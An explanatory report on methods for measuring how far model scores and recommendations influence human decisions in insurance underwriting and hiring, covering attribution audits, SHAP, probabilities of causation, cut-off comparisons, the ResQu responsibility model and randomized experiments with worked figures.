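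The audit could not attribute between 90% and 98% of the exclusions, which may be its most important result for rejected applicants. Those items stayed out under every combination. The program could switch off search methods and, in one version, bypass a rule that limited how many items each method contributed, but it could not correct the ranking model. An employer could run a similar audit and find that no permitted change would have helped an applicant, even though she was rejected because the model scored her wrongly.

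Before any replay, Li and colleagues require what they call an accountability contract. It specifies the disputed result, the components open to question, who owns each one, the alternative setting to try for each, and the stages to rerun. An employer would need to settle the same points, and to have logged:

- the application as submitted, and the facts that the software extracted from it;
- every other applicant's data and score, because a place in a ranking depends on them;
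- the versions of the model, cut-off and knock-out questions in use that day;
- the exact input and output of any language model, because a rerun may produce a different answer;
- the list as the recruiter saw it, the files she opened, and what she decided.

With these records, the employer could rerun the software but not the recruiter's judgment. Li and colleagues avoided this problem because their test system had no human reviewers and its components always gave the same output for the same input.

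### Why explaining the score is not enough

An insurer or employer may instead offer a *feature attribution*, which shows how much each input contributed to a score. A widely used method, SHAP, takes the difference between the applicant's score and an average score and uses the Shapley value to divide it among the model's inputs. If the average is 600 and the bakery scored 410, SHAP might assign −130 points to the fryer, −90 to the two fires and +30 to the location.

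This calculation leaves out the underwriter, so the numbers would be the same whether she followed the recommendation, overrode it or never saw it. They also don't show which inputs affected the outcome. If she declines every bakery with two fires, whatever its score, the 130 points for the fryer had no effect on the decision. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining an item's final ranking score from finding out why the item appeared or didn't.

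Feature attributions are still useful for finding mistakes. If the bakery removed its fryer last year, the owner can see from the −130 what to dispute. The insurer can then correct the entry and rerun the model to get a new score, but it won't know what the underwriter would have done with that score.

### What the reviewer would have decided alone

A single decision is hard to attribute mainly because usually nobody knows how the reviewer would have judged the case without the model's score. Asking her afterwards doesn't help much, because she has already seen the score and may sincerely believe she would have made the same decision without it, even if that is wrong.

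Researchers can answer such questions more easily in a simulation. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. They estimated that one failed treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the assistant at the tenth step. But they had to make assumptions about how the simulated world worked, because different causal models can fit the same observations yet give different estimates of what would have happened.

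For real decisions, statistics can usually offer at most a range of probabilities. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) studies the *probability of necessity*, the chance that an outcome would not have happened without some factor, given that both occurred. Suppose an insurer takes 200 similar applications that its model would decline and shows underwriters the model's recommendation for a random half. The underwriters decline 80 of the 100 applications with the recommendation and 30 of the 100 without it.

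If we ignore chance differences between the two groups, underwriters would have declined only 30 of the first hundred on their own, so the recommendation changed the outcome in at least 50 of the 80 declines. It changed the outcome in at most 70, because underwriters would have accepted only 70 of the hundred without it. The probability of necessity is therefore between 62.5% (50/80) and 87.5% (70/80). The lower figure is exact if a recommendation to decline never prompts an underwriter to accept a case she would otherwise have declined, though an underwriter who distrusts the model might do so. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains how partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow such ranges.

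Chockler and Halpern would average the recommendation's degree of responsibility over the possibilities. Its responsibility is 1 if the underwriter would not have declined without it, and 1/2 if the underwriter would have declined anyway. With the figures above, the average is between 0.81 and 0.94. They call this average a degree of blame, which depends on what a particular person knew or should have known.

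Without an experiment, the range can be far wider. An insurer's ordinary records show how often underwriters declined cases with and without an adverse recommendation, but those two groups probably also differed in risk. Tian and Pearl show that such records alone, with no further assumptions, are compatible with any probability of necessity from 0 to 100%. Other statistics calculated from past decisions, including measures from information theory, also describe groups of cases. Even the experiment can't show whether the recommendation caused the underwriter to decline this bakery. To show that, she would have had to record her own judgement before she saw the score.

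## Estimating influence from past decisions

If an insurer never asked its underwriters for a judgement before showing them the model's score, analysts can still estimate the score's influence from past decisions, which often number in the thousands. There are several methods, each of which replaces the missing judgement with an assumption, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurate that assumption is.

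Suppose an insurer's records contain 1,000 submissions, each with the model's recommendation and an underwriter's decision:

| Model's recommendation | Underwriter declined | Underwriter accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Accept | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 206 | 794 | 1,000 |

### Agreement and override rates

The underwriters followed the recommendation in 974 cases (190 declines and 784 acceptances), an agreement rate of 97.4%. They overrode the other 26 recommendations, including 5% of those to decline (10 of 200) and 2% of those to accept (16 of 800).

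If the insurer had acted on every recommendation without review, exactly 26 outcomes would have been different. This is the underwriters' influence compared with no review. The figures don't show how many outcomes the model changed, because nobody recorded what the underwriters would have decided without it.

Two imaginary offices could both produce this table. In the copying office, underwriters glance at the recommendation and accept it unless something in the file surprises them. Without the model, they would have decided 200 of the cases differently. In the independent office, a software fault has hidden the recommendation all year, so removing the model would change no outcomes. The underwriters there read every file and still reach the model's answer 974 times because they consider the same information, such as fire history, fryers and finances.

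Correcting an agreement rate for chance, as some statistics do, can't show whether one party copied the other. Two parties who declined cases at these rates without regard to the facts would agree about 68% of the time, so chance certainly doesn't explain 97.4% agreement. Copying could explain it, but so could both parties responding to the same facts, and the agreement rate fits both explanations equally well.

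Experimenters separate influence from agreement by asking people to decide both before and after seeing a system's advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients this way with an AI system. Their measures of reliance exclude all cases where the first answer already matched the advice, since nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the system or simply agreed with it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used a sequential design, typically an answer, then the advice, then a final answer. They point out that alignment with a system doesn't reveal how its advice influenced people.

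Recording underwriters' answers before they see the advice reveals the difference between the two offices. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates how often people accept advice using only the cases where they first disagreed with it. In the copying office, underwriters would have disagreed at first in 226 cases and switched in 200 of them (88%). In the independent office, they would have disagreed in 26 and switched in none. Where a dataset had no first answers, the paper compared people who saw the advice with a separate group who did not, following the logic of a randomised test.

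An agreement rate also depends on which cases go into it. An underwriter who accepted everything unread would agree with this model 80% of the time, because it recommends accepting 800 of the 1,000 cases. If 600 of the acceptances had involved no underwriter, the rate for the 400 reviewed cases would be 93.5% (374 of 400). Accepting the bakery but adding 15% to its premium also counts as agreement in the table.

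*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled on a right acceptance rate, so they usually judge reliance by whether the advice was correct. An acceptance rate above the system's accuracy is one warning sign of overreliance. An insurer can't check for this with agreement figures alone, because they don't show how often the recommendations were right.

### Regression and policy capturing

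A more ambitious method is to fit an equation that predicts the underwriter's decision from both the score and the facts she saw, such as previous fires, deep fryers and the age of the building. Each input's weight is the change in the predicted decision when that input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. If the score has a large weight even with the facts included, the analyst concludes that it influenced her. Psychologists call this *policy capturing* because the equation is meant to describe the policy behind a person's judgements.

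The method assumes that the equation includes everything relevant the underwriter knew. Suppose an agent tells her by phone that the owner is short of cash, and the model's score reflects the same problem through credit data. The call isn't in the records, so the equation attributes its effect to the score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats such gaps as likely wherever people make the decisions, because human reviewers use discretion and information that administrative data leave out.

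A worse problem arises when the model computes its score from the same facts that are in the equation. Suppose the model starts each bakery at 600 points, subtracts 130 for a fryer and 45 for each fire, and adds 30 for a good location, which gives our bakery its 410. The records may show that underwriters are much less willing to accept a bakery with a fryer, but they can't show how much of that reluctance comes from the fryer itself and how much from the 130-point deduction. An equation with all the weight on the score fits the data exactly as well as one with all the weight on the facts, and so does any mixture of the two. More data won't help, because every new bakery with a fryer also loses 130 points.

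If a model always gives the same score for the same facts, records alone cannot separate the effect of the score on an underwriter's decision from the effect of the facts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved a general version of this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They studied predictions that change the outcomes they predict, such as a lender's risk score that can raise a borrower's interest rate and so make default more likely. The same algebra applies to a score that changes an underwriter's decision. They liken the task to fitting a regression to "two perfectly correlated covariates".

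Real scores usually draw on some outside data that the analyst doesn't have, so the overlap is rarely total, but near-total overlap still makes the score's weight hard to estimate. If the recorded facts explain 99% of the variation in the score, the margin of error on its weight is ten times what it would be with no overlap. The analyst then learns about as much about that weight from the 1,000 submissions as from ten without overlap. The estimated weight may swing from large to negligible when someone adds a variable or drops a month of data.

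*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982), a psychological study, estimated how 14 people weighted cues under three different patterns of correlation among those cues. The raw weights, in units of rating per unit of cue, did not change significantly across the patterns. Simple correlations and standardized weights, which people often present as "importance", did. So an analyst who reports weights at all should report raw ones. But a test on 14 people could easily miss a real change. Even a weight that is right on average can still be too imprecise to be useful in one insurer's data, and when cues overlap completely, there is no unique weight to report.

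Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did find ways to estimate the model's influence. One uses randomness in the predictions, which amounts to an experiment. Another relies on the model being more complicated than the person's own judgement. Suppose the score falls with the square of a building's age, whereas an underwriter's own worry rises by the same amount each year. If the rate of declined applications then curves upwards with age, the curve must come from the score. But the analyst has to know in advance how the underwriter's own judgement varies with age. An experienced underwriter may well think that a 90-year-old building is far more than twice as bad as a 45-year-old one, and the method would then attribute her opinion to the model.

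The same paper tested these ideas on census records with simulated effects. When the conditions for separating the effects did not hold, adding the prediction to the equation made forecasts of what would happen under a new model less accurate. An insurer that puts the score into a regression and takes its weight as a measure of influence can therefore end up worse off than if it had left the score out.

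A change of model sometimes helps an insurer estimate how much the score influences underwriters' decisions. If version 1 gave a certain kind of bakery 410 and version 2 gives it 480, the insurer can compare decisions made on the same facts with different scores. It must assume that nothing else changed at the same time, such as the underwriters' instructions or the price of reinsurance. It also needs the old scores, which many organisations have not kept.

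### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Suppose the insurer's model recommends declining any submission that scores below 450. A business at 449 is practically the same risk as one at 450, but the underwriter sees "Decline" on one and "Accept" on the other. If she declines many more of the 449s, the recommendation is probably the reason. Statisticians call this comparison a *regression discontinuity* design. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) describes the same setup in criminal courts, where an algorithm scores a defendant and recommends jail or release based on a fixed threshold.

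Suppose 20 of the 1,000 submissions scored between 440 and 449, and underwriters declined 14 of them (70%). Another 20 scored between 450 and 459, and underwriters declined six (30%). The 40-percentage-point jump implies that the recommendation changed about eight of the 20 outcomes just below the cut-off. With so few cases, the true jump could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 70 points. Analysts with more data fit a trend on each side and measure the gap where the trends reach the cut-off, which accounts for the small difference in risk between the two groups.

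The result compares a recommendation to decline with a recommendation to accept. It doesn't show what the underwriters would have done with no recommendation.

The estimate also applies only near the cut-off. The other 180 submissions with a recommendation to decline scored below 440, and underwriters declined 176 of them. Perhaps these were such poor risks that any underwriter would have declined them anyway, in which case the recommendation changed only the eight outcomes near the cut-off. If it had the same effect on all 200, it changed 80. We can't tell from the records which figure is closer, because no business scoring 300, for example, was ever labelled "Accept". Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the estimate extends to all cases if the effect of the recommendation adds to the effect of the facts and is the same size whatever the facts are. That is hard to believe here, because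 underwriters presumably rely more on a recommendation when a case is close. The method therefore gives no estimate for our bakery, which scored 410.

Three things can spoil the comparison even at the cut-off:

- Something else may change there. If every case below 450 also goes to a senior underwriter, or requires a written reason for acceptance, the jump measures the whole package.
- Agents may know the line. If they adjust an application until it reaches 450, the cases just above it belong to the more determined agents and are no longer comparable with those just below.
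- The insurer may have scored a case more than once. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines this for hospital alerts, which go out when a patient's risk score crosses a threshold. Using the highest score of the stay correctly identifies who triggered an alert, but the staff's response to an alert may alter the later scores. In underwriting, a question from the underwriter may lead the owner to remove the fryer, which raises the next score.

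If the software failed to show some recommendations, the analyst can still use the cut-off. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points to a "fuzzy" version of the design for scores that inform what happens without determining it. Suppose underwriters saw "Decline" in only 80% of the cases just below 450, and in none above. Dividing the 40-point jump by 0.8 gives an effect of 50 points in the cases where the label appeared.

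Hiring is less suited to the method. *Algorithm as Experiment* notes that where places are limited, a recommendation about one person may depend on the characteristics of others. If a recruiter has time for forty files a day, the cut-off moves with each day's applicants, so the analyst needs each day's full ranking. The paper also gives the example of a decision tree with three end points, which produces at most three different scores. There may then be no cases close to the cut-off.

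A jump at the cut-off can also be misread. An underwriter who sees the number as well as the label knows that 449 and 450 mean nearly the same thing, so information explains little of the difference in how she treats them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) offers one explanation, that a recommendation can raise the perceived cost of an error. If a business burns down, an underwriter who accepted it despite a "Decline" label has more to explain than one who followed the advice. The number itself may also make her wary of every score in the 400s. That effect changes gradually with the score and produces no jump, so an insurer that finds no jump at the cut-off has not shown that its model lacks influence.

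### The Responsibility Quantification model

None of these methods produces the single percentage that managers tend to ask for. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call it causal responsibility and distinguish it from legal liability, so it is closest to influence. They considered the 1/(k+1) degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern also use, but did not adopt it because it deals with one known set of actions. They wanted a measure that averages over many uncertain events and that a designer could estimate before building a system.

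The measure uses *entropy*, a quantity from information theory for how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome Z whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The reviewer's share is the uncertainty left in the outcome once the system's output Y is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

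reviewer's share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

For the 1,000 submissions, the calculation has three steps.

1. Underwriters declined 20.6% and accepted 79.4%. The total uncertainty is −0.206 log₂ 0.206 − 0.794 log₂ 0.794, or about 0.73 bits.
2. After a recommendation to decline, underwriters declined 95%, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. After a recommendation to accept, they declined 2%, which leaves 0.14 bits. Weighting these by 200 and 800 cases gives about 0.17 bits.
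3. The underwriters' share is 0.17/0.73, or about 0.23.

The 23% is a share of uncertainty, not of cases. A manager who hears it may think underwriters decided 230 submissions, when they changed 26.

The share is 0 when the output completely determines the outcome and 1 when the two are unrelated, so it can differ greatly from an override rate. An underwriter who did the opposite of every recommendation would have an override rate of 100% but a share of 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision. The share is undefined for an underwriter who accepted every submission, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

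Douer and Meyer's full definition removes the uncertainty explained by everything the system produced, including the data it gathered and its analysis, whereas the calculation above used only its recommendation. In the cut-off example, overrides were much more common close to 450, so the score helps to predict them. Sorting the submissions into the four score bands used there (below 440, the 440s, the 450s, and 460 or more) lowers the underwriters' share from 0.23 to 0.19, even though the decisions are the same. An analyst who has only the recommendations will therefore tend to report a larger share for the reviewer than one who also has the scores.

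Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system contains no noise of its own, so they attribute to the reviewer any uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known. A misclick or a fixed rule therefore counts as the reviewer's contribution if the recommendation doesn't predict it. An underwriter who decided by tossing a coin would get a share of 1. If biBERK's practice of declining referrals without a written explanation accounted for the 16 extra declines in the table, those declines would count as the underwriters' contribution even though they resulted from a clerical rule.

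Douer and Meyer illustrated the measure's implications for design with a weapon that classifies targets automatically and an operator who can always overrule it. They assumed an ideally rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%. Keeping a person "in the loop" had little effect on what the weapon did, even though the operator had full authority over it.

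### The laboratory test

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether the predictions would hold for real people, who are not ideally rational. In the experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A light showed red if a classification system judged the item defective and green if not. Participants then accepted or rejected the item. They gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

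Douer and Meyer controlled the accuracy of both the aids and the students. The weaker aid classified 69% of items correctly and the stronger one 87%. They varied how much the lengths overlapped, so that half the students had a task on which unaided people could do about as well as the weaker aid, and the other half had one on which unaided people could match the stronger aid. Each student classified 100 items with each aid, and only the last 50 counted.

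In a second experiment, each of 30 students did the harder task with two versions of the stronger aid. One version weighed errors as the students' payoffs did. The other was weighted so heavily against missing defects that it also flagged 65% of the good items. Under the theory, people should rely much less on this second version, even though both distinguish good items from bad ones equally well.

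| Students' task | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Stronger | 47% | 60% |
| Harder (second experiment) | Stronger, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Harder (second experiment) | Stronger, anxious version | 73% | 85% |

Across the six rows, the correlation between predicted and measured shares is 0.98. The theory ranked the cases very well, but it greatly underestimated the human share in the two cases where the aid was much better than the person. It predicted 12%, while the students' shares were 46% and 43%. The students overestimated their own ability and second-guessed the light. In the first experiment, they were less accurate than the aid would have been alone, so a large human share does not mean that the decisions were good.

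Douer and Meyer calculated the predicted share by applying their formula to ideal choices, and the measured share by applying it to the students' actual choices. Because both shares come from the same formula, a close match shows that the students behaved roughly as the theory expected, but not that the formula measures influence. Testing that would have required a separate measurement, such as what the same students chose without the light.

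The students also rated how much they had relied on the aid, and the group averages of these ratings correlated at 0.94 with the measured shares. But the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on how much they themselves had contributed. Most of the students were studying engineering. They learned after every item whether they had been right, while underwriters may wait years to find out.

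### Measures for past events

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adapts the 2018 model, which was meant to help designers look ahead, so that investigators can use it to examine past events. It provides one measure for a series of decisions and two for a single event.

For a series of decisions, Douer and Meyer apply the same formula to the observed frequencies, as in the calculation that gave 0.23. The result is valid only if neither the reviewers nor the model changed their behavior during the series. Suppose the 1,000 submissions were split evenly between two half-years, and the underwriters overrode nothing in the first half and made all 26 overrides in the second, after a new manager told them to read the files. Their share would be 0 in the first half and about 0.39 in the second, so 0.23 would describe neither period. Douer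 and Meyer advise limiting the calculation to stable periods.

For a single event there are no frequencies, so they compare beliefs instead. The investigator works out three probabilities: what a rational person would conclude from the system's output alone, from her own information alone, and from both together. The person's share depends on how far the combined belief has moved from the system's:

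person's share = D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, person)]

Here D is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely incompatible ones.

Their worked example also applies to underwriting. The model flags a business as likely to have a large loss, and its evidence alone puts the probability at 72%. What the underwriter saw on her visit suggests only 1%. Together they give 8%, which is much closer to her estimate. The distances are 0.58 for the model and 0.16 for the underwriter, so her share of the decision is 0.58/0.74, or 79%. Her share is larger because her evidence was much stronger in this case, even though the model in the example is generally more accurate.

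The remaining measure rates how reasonable the action was given the combined belief, and is closer to a measure of blame than of influence. The investigator puts a value on each result, works out the expected value of each action, and divides e raised to the chosen action's expected value by e raised to the best action's expected value. In the example, ignoring the flag has an expected value of 7.6 and following it has −8.4, so ignoring it scores the maximum of 1 and following it scores almost 0. If the underwriter ignores the flag and the business then has its large loss, she still acted reasonably, since she could expect that result 8% of the time.

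Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the exponential gives most actions a score close to 0 or 1. The score also depends on the units used for payoffs. In one of their close cases, the worse action scores 78%. Multiplying every payoff by ten lowers that score to about 9%, even though the choice is the same.

Both single-event measures require the underwriter's own evidence to be expressed as a probability. An investigator can calculate that probability for a rectangle of known length, but for a conversation with a baker about housekeeping, someone has to guess it, and the party who hired the investigator will have an interest in the number. The measure of information also assumes that the underwriter reasons ideally from her evidence. It would still give her a 79% share if she made a careful visit and then followed the flag out of habit.

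### When the reviewer reaches the same answer independently

The most serious objection to ResQu is that a reviewer who reaches the model's answer on her own gets almost no credit for it. Underwriters in the independent office never saw the model's recommendations, so they determined all 1,000 outcomes themselves. The formula still gives them 0.23, the same as the copying office, because it uses only the table, which is identical for both offices.

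A recommendation can predict a reviewer's decision without influencing it. If two teachers mark the same essays separately, the first teacher's marks remove most of the uncertainty about the second's, though neither saw the other's marks. In the table, the recommendation removes 0.56 of the 0.73 bits of uncertainty about the reviewer's decision. Some of that reduction may be influence, and some comes from fires and fryers affecting both the recommendation and the decision, but the formula attributes all of it to the system.

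The same thing happens in Douer and Meyer's own experiment. A student on the easier task who ignored the stronger aid completely, and chose as well as the task allowed, would have had a share of about 77% by their formula, when it should be 100%. An accurate person and an accurate aid often agree, and the formula lowers the person's share because of that agreement. The gap would be wider in underwriting, because an underwriter and a model often use the same form, whereas the light and the rectangle in the experiment were separate clues to whether an item was defective.

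Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied operators at an Israeli dairy who start a cleaning cycle when a sensor shows that a milk container is empty. When a sensor reports an empty container, it is right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell on their own with 90% accuracy. Even when an operator doubts an alert, there is a 99.8% chance that the container is empty, and a needless climb up the ladder to check costs the dairy 750 shekels. The best policy is therefore always to follow the alert, so the calculated human share is zero. But when presented with a case in which following an alert had ruined a full container, the shift supervisor and two managers held the operator fully responsible.

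Zero is a fair answer if the question is what the dairy would lose by connecting the sensor directly to the cleaning system. Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the human's *unique* contribution, and an operator who always does what the sensor indicates adds nothing unique. The same reasoning applies to the independent office. If the insurer replaced those underwriters with the model, only 26 of 1,000 outcomes would change, which is useful to know when deciding whether to keep paying for the review.

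The defence fails if an analyst subtracts the reviewer's share from 100% and attributes the rest to the model. In the independent office, this would attribute 77% of decisions to a model that had no part in them. To treat both sides equally, the analyst would also have to calculate the model's unique share, using the uncertainty left in the outcomes once the reviewers' own judgements are known. That share is zero for the independent office, so most of the total belongs uniquely to neither party. It would be well above zero for the copying office, but calculating it requires knowing what each underwriter would have decided alone, which is the one column missing from the table.

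## Testing influence by changing what reviewers see

An insurer can run an experiment to find out what its underwriters would have decided without the model. The simplest is to hide the model's output on some submissions and compare those decisions with the rest.

### Hiding the recommendation on a random sample

Suppose 2,000 submissions arrive and the model recommends declining 400 of them. The insurer randomly picks half of those 400 and half of the other 1,600, and shows underwriters the model's recommendation only for those it picked. Apart from what the underwriters saw, the two groups differ only by chance.

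The software must still score the cases where reviewers don't see its output, and store the results. Otherwise, nobody could tell afterwards which of them the model would have declined. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe such a tool as "silently deployed".

Suppose the group with visible recommendations produces the same decisions as the 1,000 submissions in the earlier table:

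| Model's recommendation | Submissions in each group | Declined, recommendation shown | Declined, recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 200 | 190 | 120 |
| Accept | 800 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 206 | 160 |

When the recommendation was hidden, underwriters agreed with the model in 880 cases (120 declines and 760 acceptances), or 88%. When it was shown, they agreed in 97.4%, so most of that agreement can be explained without the recommendation's influence. Showing the recommendation added 94 agreements per 1,000 submissions, with 70 more declines among the flagged cases and 24 fewer among the rest. Because these changes partly cancel, an insurer that looked only at its overall decline rate would see a rise of 46 per 1,000.

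The recommendation changed at least 94 decisions, and the true number may be higher because opposite changes within a row cancel out. A "Decline" label might prompt an underwriter to read a file more closely, discover a new extinguishing system and accept a bakery she would otherwise have declined. If that happened in five of the 200 flagged cases, 75 others must have changed from accept to decline to produce the net difference of 70, for a total of 80 changes. The table's totals are consistent with up to 146 changes across both rows, and they don't include changes to premiums.

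Chance adds more uncertainty. With groups of this size, the 94 could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 115.

Smaller effects need larger samples. If an insurer suspects that a new warning raises the decline rate from 10% to 15%, it needs about 680 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5% would take about 2,500 cases per group. Only cases that would carry the warning count, so if one submission in five would carry it, the insurer needs about 6,800 submissions to get 680 cases per group.

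In hiring, an employer can't hide one applicant's score in a ranked list without affecting the others, and the applicant's position would still reveal much of the score. The employer can instead randomise by vacancy, showing recruiters some lists in the model's order and others in random order. The number of vacancies then limits how small an effect the test can detect, however many people apply.

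Letting recruiters choose when to use the model would be easier but would make the comparison unreliable. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines a recruiting service where recruiters decide for each job whether to look at the AI's recommendations, often based on how hard the job seems to fill. If they choose different candidates when they use the AI, the reason may be the type of job rather than the AI's recommendations.

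Courts have run this kind of experiment on real cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which a judge deciding whether to release people after arrest received a risk score and a recommendation in randomly selected cases. *Triage Score* (2026) covers a related trial in Utah, for which the researchers also obtained the affidavits and other materials the judges saw. An insurer that keeps the full file can likewise examine which kinds of cases the score influences most.

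### When reviewers get used to the model

An underwriter who has worked with a model for a year may have learned to rate risks the way it does. Hiding the score on a new submission doesn't undo that, so her decisions without the score may no longer show what she would have decided if the insurer had never bought the model.

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects that a simple comparison mixes together. They define them in terms of results, such as patients' health, but the same subtraction works for decisions. Suppose an underwriter declines flagged bakeries at these rates:

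- 60% if she has never used the model;
- 75% the first time she sees its recommendation;
- 95% after a year of seeing recommendations;
- 70% if the insurer takes them away after that year.

The *global* effect of the model is 35 percentage points (95 minus 60). It consists of an *immediate* effect of 15 points and a *habituation* effect of 20, as she comes to rely on the model. The *skilling* effect, the change in her unaided decisions after a year with the model, is 10 points. If the insurer starts hiding recommendations on random cases after a year, it will compare 95% with 70% and report an effect of 25 points, which understates the global effect by 10.

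*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) likewise shows that a trial can underestimate an effect because of how it assigns cases to judges. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with the related problem of people's behaviour changing over repeated use.

Their solution is to randomise people as well as time. Some underwriters always see recommendations and some never do, while others start or stop on staggered dates. This requires many underwriters, because decisions by the same person resemble one another. If each handles 100 cases and differences between underwriters account for 5% of the variation in decisions, comparing groups of underwriters takes about six times as many cases as it would if the decisions were independent. A small insurer may have to accept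 the simpler test and treat its result as an underestimate.

### Recording a judgement first

To find out which decisions the model changed, the insurer needs the underwriter to judge each case before she sees the model's recommendation and again afterwards. Researchers call this design a *judge-advisor system*.

When the decision is an amount, researchers often report the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

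Suppose the underwriter first prices the bakery at $10,000, the model's price is $8,000, and she settles on $8,500. She has moved $1,500 of the $2,000 gap towards the model's price, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer can be close to a model's for different reasons, which the weight of advice helps to distinguish. An underwriter who starts at $8,400 and ends at $8,300 finishes closer to the model than her colleague did because she started near its figure, but her weight is only 0.25.

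*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio is unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. If she starts at $8,050 and ends at $7,900, the $150 change gives a weight of 3. If she ends at $8,150 instead, the weight is −2. When the first answer equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Some researchers replace values outside the range with the nearest limit, as *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) did in a test of how people use ChatGPT-style advice on savings. That would turn the 3 into a 1 and record a trivial adjustment as complete adoption of the advice. An insurer should therefore also report the changes in dollars.

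People sometimes revise an answer simply because they have looked at the file again. To measure this, the insurer can ask for a second answer on some files without showing any advice, and subtract the average revision on those files from the average revision when advice is shown.

Asking reviewers for a first judgement may also change how they work. The recruiter at the haulage firm who approves each day's list with one click would have to open the files to record a judgement. The test would then measure the tool's influence on a recruiter who reads applications, which she normally doesn't do. An insurer can check for this by requiring first judgements on a random half of cases and comparing the final decisions with those in the other half.

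The test should also show reviewers the model's advice every time, even when it matches their first decision. In the experiment from *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw advice only when it differed from their first decision. This saved time, and in a pilot with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. But participants learned this pattern, so they could treat the absence of advice as confirmation.

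### Altering the score on test files

Past records often can't separate the effect of a score from the effect of the facts behind it, because the same facts produce the same score. An experimenter can separate them by giving different underwriters the same file with different scores. If 70% decline a bakery when the file shows a score of 410 and 40% decline it when the file shows 600, the score caused the 30-point difference, apart from chance. The experimenter can also test combinations that never occur in the records, such as a good score for a terrible building.

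The test should use invented files, or closed cases with the names and the original decision removed. If it used live applications, the insurer would knowingly give underwriters false information that could lead them to refuse someone cover. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, call it "ethically impermissible" to disadvantage real applicants this way. Hiding a score is easier to justify, because every applicant still gets an ordinary human review. The exception is when the insurer knows that its underwriters make harmful mistakes without the score.

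Lee and colleagues varied the scores shown with live applications to a selective US university without knowingly showing anyone a worse score. They trained two models on slightly different years of admissions data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

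When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher of the two scores raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference well within chance. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often, apparently because the officers responded to much the same qualities as the models. An analyst working from records could easily mistake this pattern for influence.

The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so even one extra point would have raised their chances by roughly a quarter. Every officer saw some score, so the result doesn't show what they would have done without one.

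### The University of Washington experiment

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent experiment on hiring. The researchers recruited 528 people online in the US to choose candidates for one of 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

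In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The résumés signalled race through names and membership of student or cultural associations. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could pick four of similar quality for each job. The researchers included a plainly unqualified fifth candidate to disguise the purpose of the study and catch inattentive participants.

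Each participant completed four rounds. The first had no AI recommendations. The other three, in random order, had simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral recommendations included one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased ones included both white candidates and neither non-white candidate, or the reverse. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, and used either those rates or the same rates with the groups reversed.

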